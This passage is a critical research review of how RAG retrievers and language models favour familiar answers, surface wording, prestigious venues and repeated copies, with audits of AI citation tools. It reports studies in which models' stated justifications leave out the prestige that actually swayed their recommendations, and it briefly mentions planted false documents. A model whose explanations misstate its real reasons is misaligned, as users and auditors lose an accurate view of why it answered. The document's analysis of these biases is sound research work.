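The correlations are modest, and even the highest, 0.52, means that the knowledge score accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the gap. The preference rates are more striking. Qwen3-Embedding-8B chose the expected answer 94.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a retriever that ignored the answer. In the wrong-relation contrast, it chose sentences like the one about Roy's death in 65% of cases, although a retriever that followed the question would never choose them.

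The wrong-relation rates depend heavily on the wording, though. DPR preferred the wrong relation for every question about a manufacturer, but for only 0.9% of questions about a native language. The substitutes for "manufactured by" included "owned by", which changes the meaning much less than most substitutes do.

A more basic objection is that the expected answer was always the recorded fact, so a retriever that prefers it may help the user. Avigad and colleagues also excluded every case where the model favoured the alternative. These cases made up between 16% and 41% of the pool, depending on the retriever, and are arguably the most important for minority evidence, because the correct passage contradicts the answer the model expects.

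They partly answered this objection with QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have several correct answers. For each question, they compared an answer that the model ranked among its five most likely words with correct answers that it ranked below 20th. The retrievers searched real passages instead of template sentences. In the top 100 results, all the retrievers tended to rank evidence for the familiar answer higher. However, the comparison doesn't control for how much people have written about each answer, and a familiar answer probably appears in more passages.

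The expectation seems to come from the language model's original training. Avigad and colleagues computed the knowledge score from the model before it became a retriever, and the correlations in the answer contrast were similar, at 0.13 to 0.60. They expect the bias to strengthen as encoders learn more facts.

The template sentences dealt with countries, languages and the like, and none of them varied a passage's stance. They therefore don't show whether a retriever will rank reports of a drug's harms lower when its language model assigns a higher probability to statements that the drug is safe, though this may well happen.

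### Short, early, literal and repeated wording

Retrievers also have preferences unrelated to the answer. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked the sentence stating each fact, so they could move, shorten or pad the text around it. They made 250 pairs for each feature and tested COCO-DR, RetroMAE, two versions of Dragon and two of Contriever.

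The retrievers generally scored the key sentence higher when it stood alone than when the rest of the article followed it. They also scored a document higher when the key sentence came at the start instead of the end. When a question called an architect "Seyhun", a document with that spelling scored higher than one that called him "Houshang Seyhoun". Extra sentences that repeated the subject's name also raised the score, although they added nothing to the answer.

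Fayyaz and colleagues report these preferences as paired t-statistics:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here d̄ is the average difference in score between the two documents, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and n is the number of pairs. With 250 pairs, even a small difference gives a large t if it is consistent. For exact spelling, Dragon+ had a t of 16.6, so the average difference was about one standard deviation, a large effect by the usual standards. Most of the retrievers also scored a document higher when it contained the answer, but this effect was often less consistent than the effect of these surface features. The version of Contriever without supervised training tended to score the document without the answer higher.

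Some of these preferences are reasonable, since a short passage that gets straight to the point is easier for the generator to use. They become a problem when a retriever ranks a short, useless passage above a long, useful one. Fayyaz and colleagues tested this with pairs of documents. One document repeated the subject's name but did not contain the answer. The other contained the answer between two blocks of four unrelated sentences. For a question about who published a video game, for example, the document with the answer was mostly about a town in Nigeria. Every retriever preferred the document with the answer in fewer than 10% of cases, from 0.4% for the unsupervised Contriever to 8.0% for ReasonIR-8B, a much larger model.

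This test is severe because eight of the nine sentences in the right document were about another subject, and a retriever that compresses a whole document into one embedding will place it near that subject. Systems that split documents into passages should produce few passages with so much unrelated text.

Fayyaz and colleagues also report a 34% drop in downstream performance, which measures the damage done by a planted falsehood that retrievers rank highly. They gave various documents to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o and scored the answers. With the right document, the models answered 88.0% and 93.6% of questions correctly. With the useless document, accuracy fell slightly below the level with no document. The 34% drop, also relative to no document, came from a version of the useless document with a false answer added. The surface preferences alone reduce accuracy by roughly as much as the right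 document would have raised it.

The "raised transaminases" case report may rank lower because its wording is unfamiliar and it mentions the finding only once, near the end. Its main advantage is that case reports tend to be short.

### What query rewriting changes

Many RAG systems have a language model rewrite the user's question before the search, which should at least help with wording. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masking or Mitigating?* on the same kinds of document pairs, with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 4B as the rewriters. They kept five of the six retrievers and replaced the unsupervised Contriever with ColBERTv2. Simple rewriting with Gemma cut the average size of the t-statistic by 54%, from 8.72 to 4.02.

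Much of that fall probably reflects noisier scores rather than weaker bias, because noise also shrinks the t-statistic by increasing s, its denominator. Goyal and colleagues found that after simple rewriting, the scores' correlation with the answer's position rose by 373%, from a low base of 0.11, and their correlation with repetition roughly doubled. In the combined test on three retrievers, simple rewriting barely helped. COCO-DR chose the right document in 3.6% of cases instead of 2.0%, and the other two did not improve.

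HyDE, a more elaborate method, has the language model write an imaginary passage that answers the question, then searches for documents similar to it. It reduced the average t by only 20%, but raised COCO-DR's success in the combined test from 2% to 20%. Yet HyDE also nearly doubled COCO-DR's average t on the individual features, so at least one of the two measures must be a poor predictor of how a retriever will behave. First training the language model on the article behind each pair raised success in the combined test further, to 26%, but an operator couldn't do this without already knowing where the answer was.

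HyDE may also disadvantage minority evidence. Its imaginary passage contains the language model's guess at the answer, so the system searches for documents that resemble that guess. This could strengthen search-by-answer bias. Goyal and colleagues did not measure that bias or test the final answers.

### Hubs and documents that never appear

Hubs are documents that are near neighbours of very many queries. They tend to lie near the centre of the embeddings, where they are fairly close to everything. A hub can therefore take one of the five places in the results even when the query is on a rare subject with few documents around it, so it can do harm where crowding would not.

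To measure hubs, researchers run a large set of queries and count how many top-k lists each document appears in. They then calculate the skewness of these counts:

$$S=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (N_i-\mu)^3}{\sigma^3}$$

N_i is the count for document i, n is the number of documents, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts. Cubing lets a few very large counts dominate, so S is high when a small number of documents appear repeatedly.

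Madhu, Bui and colleagues (2026) took this measurement in *HypRAG*, using 100,000 MS MARCO passages, 6,980 queries and ten results per query. They compared their own "hyperbolic" encoder, which places embeddings in a curved space, with a conventional one called EucBERT. They also varied the pooling method, which is how an encoder combines its numbers for individual tokens into one embedding.

| Encoder | Pooling method | Skewness | Passages never retrieved |
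|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | One special token stands for the whole passage | 141.4 | 97.45% |
| EucBERT | Average of all tokens | 71.3 | 74.30% |
| Hyperbolic | New weighted average | 17.0 | 61.60% |

The 97.45% figure comes from only one pooling method in an experimental encoder. Many ordinary retrievers, including Dragon and COCO-DR, also pool with one special token, but the test did not include them.

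The 6,980 queries had 69,800 places to fill between them, so at least 30.2% of the passages had to be left out. Random assignment would have left out about 50%. EucBERT exceeded that by about 24 percentage points, and the best hyperbolic version by about 12. Many of the passages presumably answer none of the queries, so even this excess isn't all error. The skewness is therefore better evidence of hubs than the share of passages left out.

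Madhu and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which GTE, a widely available retriever, returned the same generic pages of a Samsung television manual for every query. This is hard to reconcile with the average context relevance of 0.61 out of 1 that they report for GTE on the same manual, and they were promoting a rival retriever.

### Entities that retrievers miss

Retrievers return hubs too often, but they hardly ever return some entities (people, places, works and so on). *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) calls these entities blind spots and measures them with a Retrieval Probability Score. The paper represents each entity by the first paragraph of its Wikipedia page and uses the entities linked to it in Wikidata, a public database of facts, as queries. For example, a search based on the paragraph about Romanesque architecture should find a particular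 Romanesque church. The church competes with 799 entities that have no direct link to the query, and the search succeeds if the church is in the top 50. An entity's score is the share of these searches that find it.

Contriever averaged about 0.11. Taghavi and colleagues describe this as failing in nearly 90% of valid opportunities, but a comparison with chance is more informative, since a random ranking would score 50/800, or about 0.06, and Contriever scored less than twice that. The queries may partly explain the low score. For instance, Wikidata links a person to a country, but a paragraph about the country gives a retriever little reason to pick out that person.

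The misses were partly predictable, however. Across eight retrievers, simple models given only an entity's embedding predicted its score with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78. An operator could therefore identify likely blind spots before deploying a system.

Taghavi and colleagues use these predictions in a remedy called ARGUS, which works while the system is building its index:

1. A program finds the names in each document and predicts a score for each one.
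2. If the score is below 0.3, ARGUS looks the name up in a collection of Wikipedia first paragraphs and takes the two best matches.
3. It adds this background to a copy of the document, either by attaching the paragraphs or by having a language model insert short explanations.
4. The system indexes the copies alongside the originals.

ARGUS raised nDCG@10 by an average of 4.5 points on three benchmarks of difficult searches. This score, out of 100, is higher when a retriever places relevant documents near the top of its first ten results. Extra copies of a document also give it more chances to be retrieved, so Taghavi and colleagues tried replacing each original with a single expanded version. Most of the gain from the language-model version remained.

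It's less clear that the diagnosis matters much. With BGE-M3 as the retriever, ARGUS flagged 95% of the names in BRIGHT, one of the benchmarks, so it ruled out very few. On three BRIGHT subjects, adding random Wikipedia text raised BGE-M3's score only from 10.4 to 10.9, while adding text about the flagged names raised it to 13.9. Explaining the names in a document evidently helps, whether or not a model picks them out first.

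Blind spots are also distinct from rare entities. Taghavi and colleagues cite earlier research in which embedding retrievers did far worse than keyword search on simple questions about entities, and worked mainly for entities that were common in their training. Their own main experiments don't sort entities by rarity. Every entity they measured had a Wikipedia page, and the remedy depends on such pages too. It could add a description of the doctor's drug to a harm report, but Wikipedia is unlikely to have a paragraph about a side effect that only three documents mention.

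### Do retrievers prefer machine-written text?

If retrievers favour text written by language models, a machine-written summary of more familiar findings could displace an original report, and attackers who generate their passages would gain a small advantage without extra effort. Xion and Nejdl trace the claim that they do to work from 2024, in which retrievers ranked machine paraphrases above human originals with the same meaning. A later paper proposed that retrievers favour text with low perplexity, which a language model can easily predict.

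Xion and Nejdl argue that training causes the preference for machine text. They reproduced the original result, but pointed out that all the retrievers had been fine-tuned on MS MARCO. Without that training, the same retriever's preference could change with the dataset. Unsupervised E5 preferred machine text on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, where its top-result scores were 20.3 for machine passages and 5.3 for human ones. On Natural Questions it preferred human text, by 33.2 to 19.7.

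Xion and Nejdl then fine-tuned three retrievers on MS MARCO and used an existing fine-tuned version of Contriever. After fine-tuning, machine text was ahead at the top rank in seven of the eight combinations of retriever and dataset. But the balance had moved towards human text in three of the eight, usually because the retriever had started with an even stronger preference for machine text, so the paper overstates the result when it calls this a consistent shift towards machine text. Fine-tuning also badly damaged some of the retrievers. On SciFact, one version of AugTriever fell from 21.7 to 3.0 for human text and from 24.3 to 6.7 for machine text. With 300 questions, the scores after fine-tuning amount to roughly nine correct top results against 20, too few to support a firm conclusion.

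Stronger evidence comes from changing who wrote the training passages. After training on the human passages from Natural Questions, Contriever scored 41.7 on human text and 14.6 on machine text. After training on Llama 2's paraphrases of the same passages, it scored 22.1 on human text and 36.7 on machine text. The retriever and the questions were the same in both cases, so training can create or reverse the preference. However, one version of AugTriever still preferred human text on Natural Questions after training on the paraphrases.

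Xion and Nejdl found little support for the perplexity explanation. Retrievers gave the higher score to the passage that was more predictable to them at rates close to the 50% expected by chance. For Contriever on SciFact, the rate was 42.2%. However, they measured predictability by attaching a word-prediction layer to an encoder that later training had altered, and this combination may not measure it very well.

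Length could explain part of the preference. The Llama 2 versions of the Natural Questions passages were about 13% shorter than the originals, and Fayyaz and colleagues found that retrievers favour short documents. Contriever was tested on the same human and machine passages before and after training, so length alone can't explain why its preference reversed, but training might have changed how much length affects its rankings.

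### From a lower score to a lost document

None of these experiments measured how often a real system loses important evidence because of these preferences. A lower score removes a document only if it drops the document below the cut-off. If the retriever passes on the top five documents, a harm report that would otherwise rank second can fall one place and still reach the generator, but one that would rank fifth cannot. The paired tests compare only two documents, so they don't measure how close either would be to the cut-off in a real collection.

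Preferences can also cancel out. The case report gains from being short but loses from its unfamiliar wording, and the net effect will differ between retrievers. To estimate the actual losses, researchers would need real questions and collections with every relevant document labelled, including the few that disagree with the rest, and MS MARCO's labels are too sparse for this.

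## Controlled tests of language models: how prestige and repetition change the choice of evidence

Suppose one of the three harm reports does make the top five. The generator then receives it with four documents that report no liver damage, some of them perhaps from famous journals. The report's effect on the answer depends on how the model weighs it against the others. To study this, researchers usually skip the search, put the documents in the prompt themselves, and change one thing at a time, such as a journal's name or the number of copies of a document.

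### Swapping the prestige of scientific papers

Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, asked eight language models to choose, from ten candidate papers, the one that best addressed a research question. They wrote 250 questions on 25 computer science topics. Each candidate came with its title, abstract, year, venue (journal or conference), citation count, and authors with their affiliations and h-indices. An author with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.

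Every model saw each list in three versions, with the titles, abstracts and order unchanged. The original version kept the papers' real details, while the swapped version exchanged those of high-prestige and low-prestige papers. For example, a sentiment analysis paper published at NAACL, a leading conference, and cited 767 times swapped details with one published in a little-known outlet and cited 60 times. The inflated version gave mid-tier papers elite venues and affiliations, three to five times as many citations, and h-indices of 50 to 80. The experiment used three wordings of the instruction and produced 17,898 usable responses.

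Swapping changed the recommendation in 39.2% of cases and inflating changed it in 21.7%. The first two columns of figures below combine the results from all three instructions.

| Model | Changed by inflation | Changed by swap | Changed by swap, neutral instruction | Changed by swap, mild instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.4% | 22.4% | 21.2% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.6% | 24.8% | 26.4% | 28.8% |
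| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 15.5% | 26.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.0% | 33.2% | 44.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 35.4% | 41.9% | 49.0% | 42.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.0% | 49.7% | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.8% | 51.6% | 60.0% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2% | 63.2% | 73.6% | 65.2% |

Some of these changes probably reflect random variation rather than prestige. Jinadu and colleagues left the models on their default settings, under which answers can vary from run to run, and they report no test in which a model answered the identical question twice. But random variation should affect both versions about equally. Even if it explained every change after inflation, the swap would still account for the other 17.5 percentage points.

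The changes only partly followed prestige. After inflation, 68.2% of the changes went to a paper with a higher prestige score, but after the swap only 40.9% did. Top-tier papers filled 30% of the places on the lists. They received 52.1% of the recommendations with their real details and 32.5% after the swap. Low-tier papers, with 20% of the places, rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. Mid-tier papers also rose, from 20.8% to 29.0%, although the swap was only between the top and low tiers. So top-tier papers lost recommendations when they lost their prestige, but many of those recommendations went to papers whose prestige had not risen.

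After the swap, the top and low tiers were both chosen about as often as they would have been at random. This suggests that content and prestige influenced the choice about equally, and that the swap made them work against each other.

Inflating papers' prestige had much less effect on how often they were chosen. The mid-tier share rose by only two percentage points, to 22.8%. Models chose inflated papers 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% by chance, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. Fake prestige apparently helped a paper little when the famous papers it competed with kept their own prestige.

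### Venue, citations and affiliation

To find out which details mattered, Jinadu and colleagues ran a pilot of 15,000 trials with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. All ten candidates had the same title and abstract, so a model that cared about content had no reason to choose one over another. From the choices they derived a prestige score:

$$\alpha = 0.353\,v + 0.292\,h_{\text{med}} + 0.187\,h_{\text{max}} + 0.137\,c + 0.031\,a$$

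Here v is the venue, h_med and h_max are the median and highest h-index among the authors, c is the citation count and a is the affiliation. Each is scaled from 0 to 1 within its topic. Venue has more than twice the weight of citations, and affiliation has almost none.

The regression behind these weights predicted the choice only weakly. Its McFadden R² was 0.033, where 0 means that the five details don't help to predict the choice at all. The weights also come from three small models, so they may not hold for GPT-5.4. They affect only the results on direction, because whether a recommendation changed doesn't depend on the score. When the researchers recalculated the direction using venue alone, 72.1% of the changes after inflation went upwards. With citations alone, the figure was 51.4%, which is no better than chance.

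### Telling a model to ignore prestige

The neutral instruction did not mention prestige. The mild one told the model to judge technical contribution and to ignore author fame, institution, h-index and citations. The strong one added venues to that list and told the model to judge by the abstract alone.

With the mild instruction, the share of justifications that mentioned prestige fell from 31.6% to 13.4%, but the share of recommendations that changed after the swap fell only from 44.2% to 41.9%. With the strong instruction, the shares were 7.6% and 31.4%, respectively. The instructions reduced mentions of prestige much more than they reduced its effect on recommendations, a difference that Jinadu and colleagues call a "say-do gap".

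The prompts created part of this gap, because both instructions also told the model to justify its choice by technical merit or research content. A model could obey by leaving prestige out of its explanation. The count of mentions is also rough, since it includes words such as "impactful" and "recent", which need not refer to prestige. Venue, the strongest influence in the pilot, made up less than 3% of the mentions. An auditor who relied on the explanations would still have missed most of the effect.

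The mild instruction also backfired in the three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview), increasing the changes by 2.4 to 4.8 points. The increase is statistically significant only when the three are combined (3.9 points, p = 0.02). Mistral 7B also showed a small rise. The mild instruction may have had this effect because it doesn't mention venue, so models that ignored citations and h-indices relied on venue instead. Jinadu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the strong instruction, which names venues, reduced the changes in all eight models.

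Other experiments have found similar gaps between models' stated and actual reasons. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave models such as LLaMA-2 Chat one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no". The paragraphs that a model called convincing had little correlation with those whose answer it gave. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the correct document for 26% of 200 questions. With about nine documents per question, guessing would have given roughly 11%, so the model did better than chance but was usually wrong.

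### Agents that run their own searches

The experiment by Jinadu and colleagues covers only computer science, allows one choice per question and supplies the papers in the prompt. The frontier models also ran without extended reasoning. Nobody rated the papers' relevance, so the results can't show whether a changed recommendation was worse.

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) removed one of these limits by letting 12 models search the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers. The models were GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, two Llama 4 models, Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 8B and three Qwen models. Every model favoured results from some websites over others that met the same requirements.

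In a follow-up test, the researchers kept each result's title and text and swapped only the websites. Among the scholarly results, labelling a result with a preferred site raised its chance of selection by 8.8 percentage points (Qwen2.5-32B) to 21.4 points (Llama 4 Maverick). The increase was about 14 points for both GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Song and colleagues also looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one of them. When the worse result came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it tended to avoid, the median agent selected the worse one 68% of the time. The figure was 2% when the sites were reversed and 19% when the model had no clear preference. These were real results that might have differed in ways the list of requirements missed, so the 68% is weaker evidence than that from exchanging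 the labels. It still suggests that the source can outweigh a visible shortcoming.

### Counting copies as witnesses

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated the effect of a majority from that of repetition. They used facts about invented people, places and organisations, so the models had no prior knowledge of them. The two tables in each of 7,440 pairs disagreed about one value, such as a date of birth. The researchers tested 13 models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

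When each table had a different type of source, the models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Schuster and colleagues then gave the social media claim extra support against a government source, and measured how far the models' preference shifted:

| Support for the social media claim | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
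| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

All 13 models came to favour the social media claim whenever its table appeared twice, even when both copies were under one user's name. They responded mainly to the repetition, although a repeated claim adds evidence only if it comes from a second user.

A sound reader would give two independent reports more weight than a report and its copy. If each report is three times as likely to appear when a claim is true as when it is false, two independent reports multiply the odds that the claim is true by nine. A report and its copy multiply them by only three.

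Instructing the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order of preference. Schuster and colleagues got better results by training Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, and adding an instruction about credibility. In a test of government sources against unattributed claims, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

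Even the way a system divides text into records can change how much weight a model gives it. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, presented the same 160 words as either one record or four to Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B. Splitting a single document into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered the probability of the answer they supported by 9 to 32 points. Both effects kept the same direction when the number of slots, the headings and the total length were held equal.

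In a RAG system, a long trial report could reach the generator as three passages and a short case report as one, which might give the trial extra weight unrelated to its evidence. OpenScholar's cap of three passages per paper would limit this effect but not remove it.

Naphade tested paraphrases, which are harder for a system to filter out than exact copies. The data were 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions with about nine web documents each. When every document opposed a model's initial answer, rewordings of a single document changed that answer more often than different documents did:

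| Model | Different documents | One document, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash model | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

The comparison may overstate the effect of repetition. A GPT-4o model wrote the paraphrases, while the different documents were text scraped from the web, and Naphade labelled three-quarters of that text as weak evidence. The average question also had fewer than five documents on each side, so different documents could run out sooner than paraphrases. With only one or two documents, different documents were more effective than paraphrases.

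Repetition also had less effect when the prompt already contained a document on each side. In that case, different documents influenced Llama 3.1 70B more than paraphrases did, but the smaller models did not show this consistently. A single dissenting document in the top five could therefore make the model less responsive to copies, even when the model still favours the majority answer.

When documents do not conflict, varied documents help a model more than repeated ones. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) tested generators with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Adding different documents raised the share of correct answers by 0.11 to 0.24 with five documents, and different documents did better than exact duplicates at every number tested. Repetition evidently does more to make a model favour a claim when documents conflict than to help it find the correct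 answer.

The influence of a majority is harder to assess. With all the documents in the prompt, the four models Naphade tested agreed with the majority on 68% to 73% of questions, well above the 50% expected by chance. But the models had learned from similar web pages and might have given the same answers without the documents.

### The first document and the model's own view

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, measured how much each document contributed to a summary by comparing how likely the finished summary was with different combinations of the documents in the prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, when four or five documents took different positions on an issue, the first document contributed 35%, compared with an even share of about 22%. When the documents described different things with the same name, the first contributed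 69%, about twice an even share for those prompts.

They report that the first document also dominated in GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two sizes of GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1 70B. But order effects vary between experiments. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to choose between a reliable source and a dubious one. Llama models favoured the earlier source, GPT-4o often favoured the later one, and order usually didn't affect Gemma models or o3-mini. Naphade found only a small advantage for the first position. Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the document supporting it came first.

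When a model gives extra weight to the first document, listing documents by rank means the retriever can influence the answer through their order as well as through which ones it selects. Shuffling the documents would spread the advantage among them over many answers, but each answer would still give extra weight to whichever document came first.

Models also tend to keep their initial answers. When given all the documents, Naphade's models reversed them on only 10.4% (Qwen3-32B) to 21.5% (the Gemini model) of questions. Larger models' answers seem to shift slightly less. A curve fitted to ten Llama and Qwen models implies about a third less shift at 70 billion parameters than at 1 billion, though the fit is loose. Naphade also reports a shift of just 0.0074 in probability for Llama 3.1 70B, but this probably understates how much individual answers moved. It almost exactly matches the change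 in the model's average answer, in which moves towards "yes" and "no" cancel out.

A user may not find out that the documents disagreed. The models in Naphade's tests detected a conflict about 90% of the time when asked to look for one. But *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) asked models only who someone was, and told them to reply with just a name. When the models drew on about 1,000 words of text, nearly all answers gave one name and did not mention the other. Without the name-only instruction, models mentioned the conflict more often, but still not in most cases.

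### When prestige is a good reason

Jinadu and colleagues count a changed recommendation as bias because the user asked for relevance and the model relied on prestige without saying so. This standard is strict, because an abstract rarely shows whether an experiment was sound, while a selective venue or a large number of citations is some evidence that other experts thought it was. A careful reader who had only the abstract might also reconsider on learning that the paper came from an unknown outlet, and the rate of changed recommendations doesn't distinguish such caution from mere deference to prestige.

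Models' preference for a venue can depend on the subject, which is one sign that the preference is justified. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) attached different venues to papers with equivalent content and tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1-Mini, Phi-4 and small Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was medicine, but only 19% of the time when it was computer vision. This looks more like a response to the journal's field of expertise than to its fame. But there were exceptions. For papers in computational linguistics, *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above a specialist translation conference.

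Another sign is that the preference weakens once the model has the information it had been inferring from the source. Song and colleagues found that when listings gave no price, agents justified choosing a preferred shop by saying it was usually cheap. When the same acceptable price was added to both products, Tulu 3 8B's selection of the preferred shop fell from 87.6% to 59.3%, as it should if price had been the main reason. Qwen3.5-27B's fell only from 96.4% to 93.6%. The shop's reliability might justify some of the remaining preference, but when a preference is that strong, the product itself has little influence on the choice.

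Models can also learn that a source's name predicts quality and keep relying on the name when it no longer does. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products from invented websites, with one site offering the better product in 80% of the pairs. When both products were equally good, the models still chose that site for 70% to 75% of the pairs.

None of these experiments directly tested whether following prestige leads a model to better choices than relying on the abstract alone. The most direct test would use papers whose quality is known independently, for example because other teams had tried to replicate them.

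Prestige is somewhat relevant to the doctor's question. Publication in a leading journal is a reason to believe that a trial was well run, but not that it was large enough to detect a rare side effect. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally reasonable, but they point out that outside interests can capture institutions and that an individual is sometimes the more credible source. A patient who reports a reaction that no trial has recorded may be such a source.

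## Audits of systems in use: which sources are cited and whether planted material gets through

Outside researchers can rarely see which documents a commercial system retrieved, let alone change them. They can ask it questions, record the sources it cites and compare those sources with a baseline, such as the typical paper in a field or a list compiled by a human expert. An audit's findings depend heavily on which baseline it uses.

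### References from memory

The widest gap in citation counts between the papers models cite and ordinary papers comes from models that did no searching. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language processing. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Small 3. Naser confirmed 40,529 of their 69,557 references in scholarly databases. The median confirmed reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for the four fields.

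These models answered from memory, so the figures describe what a generator contributes to a RAG system, not what a retriever returns. The wording of the prompts also encouraged this result, since a human expert would also name well-cited papers in response to a request for the most important and influential papers on a topic, or for the most significant recent advances.

Memory could exaggerate the gap in another way, because a model may recall a famous paper exactly but garble an obscure one, which then drops out of the confirmed set. If that were the main cause, the most accurate models should have had the lowest medians, and they didn't. GPT-5-mini had 11.4% of its references unconfirmed and a median of 1,036, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had 56.8% unconfirmed and a median of 362. But GPT-5-mini also gave about half as many references as most of the others, so it may be accurate partly because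 it keeps to famous papers.

Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, had already found the same tendency with a tighter baseline. They gave GPT-4o the title, authors, venue, year and abstract of 10,000 published papers and asked for as many references as each paper had. About 43% of the suggested references existed. In every field, the existing ones had a higher median citation count than the papers' own references. Roughly 90% of them were among the 10% most cited for their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' own references.

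Algaba and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's failures could explain this. For each paper, they counted the references GPT-4o had got right and kept only that many of the paper's real references, choosing the most cited. GPT-4o's suggestions still had more citations. Measured by embeddings, the suggestions fitted each paper's subject about as well as its real references did. GPT-4o was naming highly cited papers on the right subject, so a reader who checked the list would find nothing wrong with it, even if the only dissenting result was missing.

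Filtering out invented references can make this worse. Naser found that works cited by at least three models were real 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% for works cited by only one, and recommends using such agreement as a check. This is a sensible way to catch fabrications, but it would also discard a real safety report that only one model cited.

### When the assistant searches

Assistants that search seem to cite much less famous papers than models that don't. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, put ten questions about research metrics to Asta, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), on 29 October 2025 and again four days later. In the first round, 56 of the 262 references had more than 100 citations and 28 had none. The median was therefore at most 100, well below that of any model in Naser's audit.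 The subject was different and Asta was not asked for influential papers, so the difference can't be attributed to search alone.

The paper also lists a median for each question, ranging from 4 to 62. The medians are the same in both rounds, even for questions where most of the references changed, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake.

Asta may still inherit some popularity bias from Semantic Scholar, the database it searches, whose developers acknowledge that it emphasises title matches and highly cited recent papers. Asta's references also change when a question is repeated. Depending on the question, between 34.2% and 95.5% of the first round's references appeared again in the second, so a marginal paper left out of the first answer could be cited if the question is asked again.

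Nobody appears to have compared the citation counts of the papers a scholarly assistant or deep-research tool retrieved with those of the relevant papers it missed. HKUST Library's *Trust in AI* reports that Scite, Elicit, Consensus and Scopus AI all returned a fair number of highly cited articles. Without data on the missed articles, that result could reflect either a strong bias towards highly cited work or simply a good search.

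*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) compares the papers that five tools found with those they missed, by journal, year and access. Its benchmark is a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The reviewers had identified 102 articles that contain the phrase. The tools searched for the same articles in July and August 2026, and two of them searched again after logging in to a university library.

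| Tool | Model | Found, of 102 | Found after library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | Not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | Not tested |

Together the tools found 57 articles in the first searches. Gemini's figure may be too low, because it reported 35 articles but named only 16. Logging in almost erased the difference between Codex and Claude Code. It both opened subscription articles and got the agents past websites that had blocked them, and the test can't separate the two effects.

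Blocking also hid free articles. Before the login, Claude Code found none of the 11 articles in American Meteorological Society journals because the society's website blocked its automated requests. Codex, which was not blocked, found eight. In the journal *Weather*, articles from before about 2005 are online only as scanned images, which a search for the phrase cannot match, and the tools found two of the 11 from that period. Partly for such reasons, they found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019.

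The test used one phrase, with one run per tool. Of the 102 articles, 84 mention the plume only in passing, and an ordinary user would not need most of those. But each tool also missed at least six of the 18 articles that discuss the plume at length.

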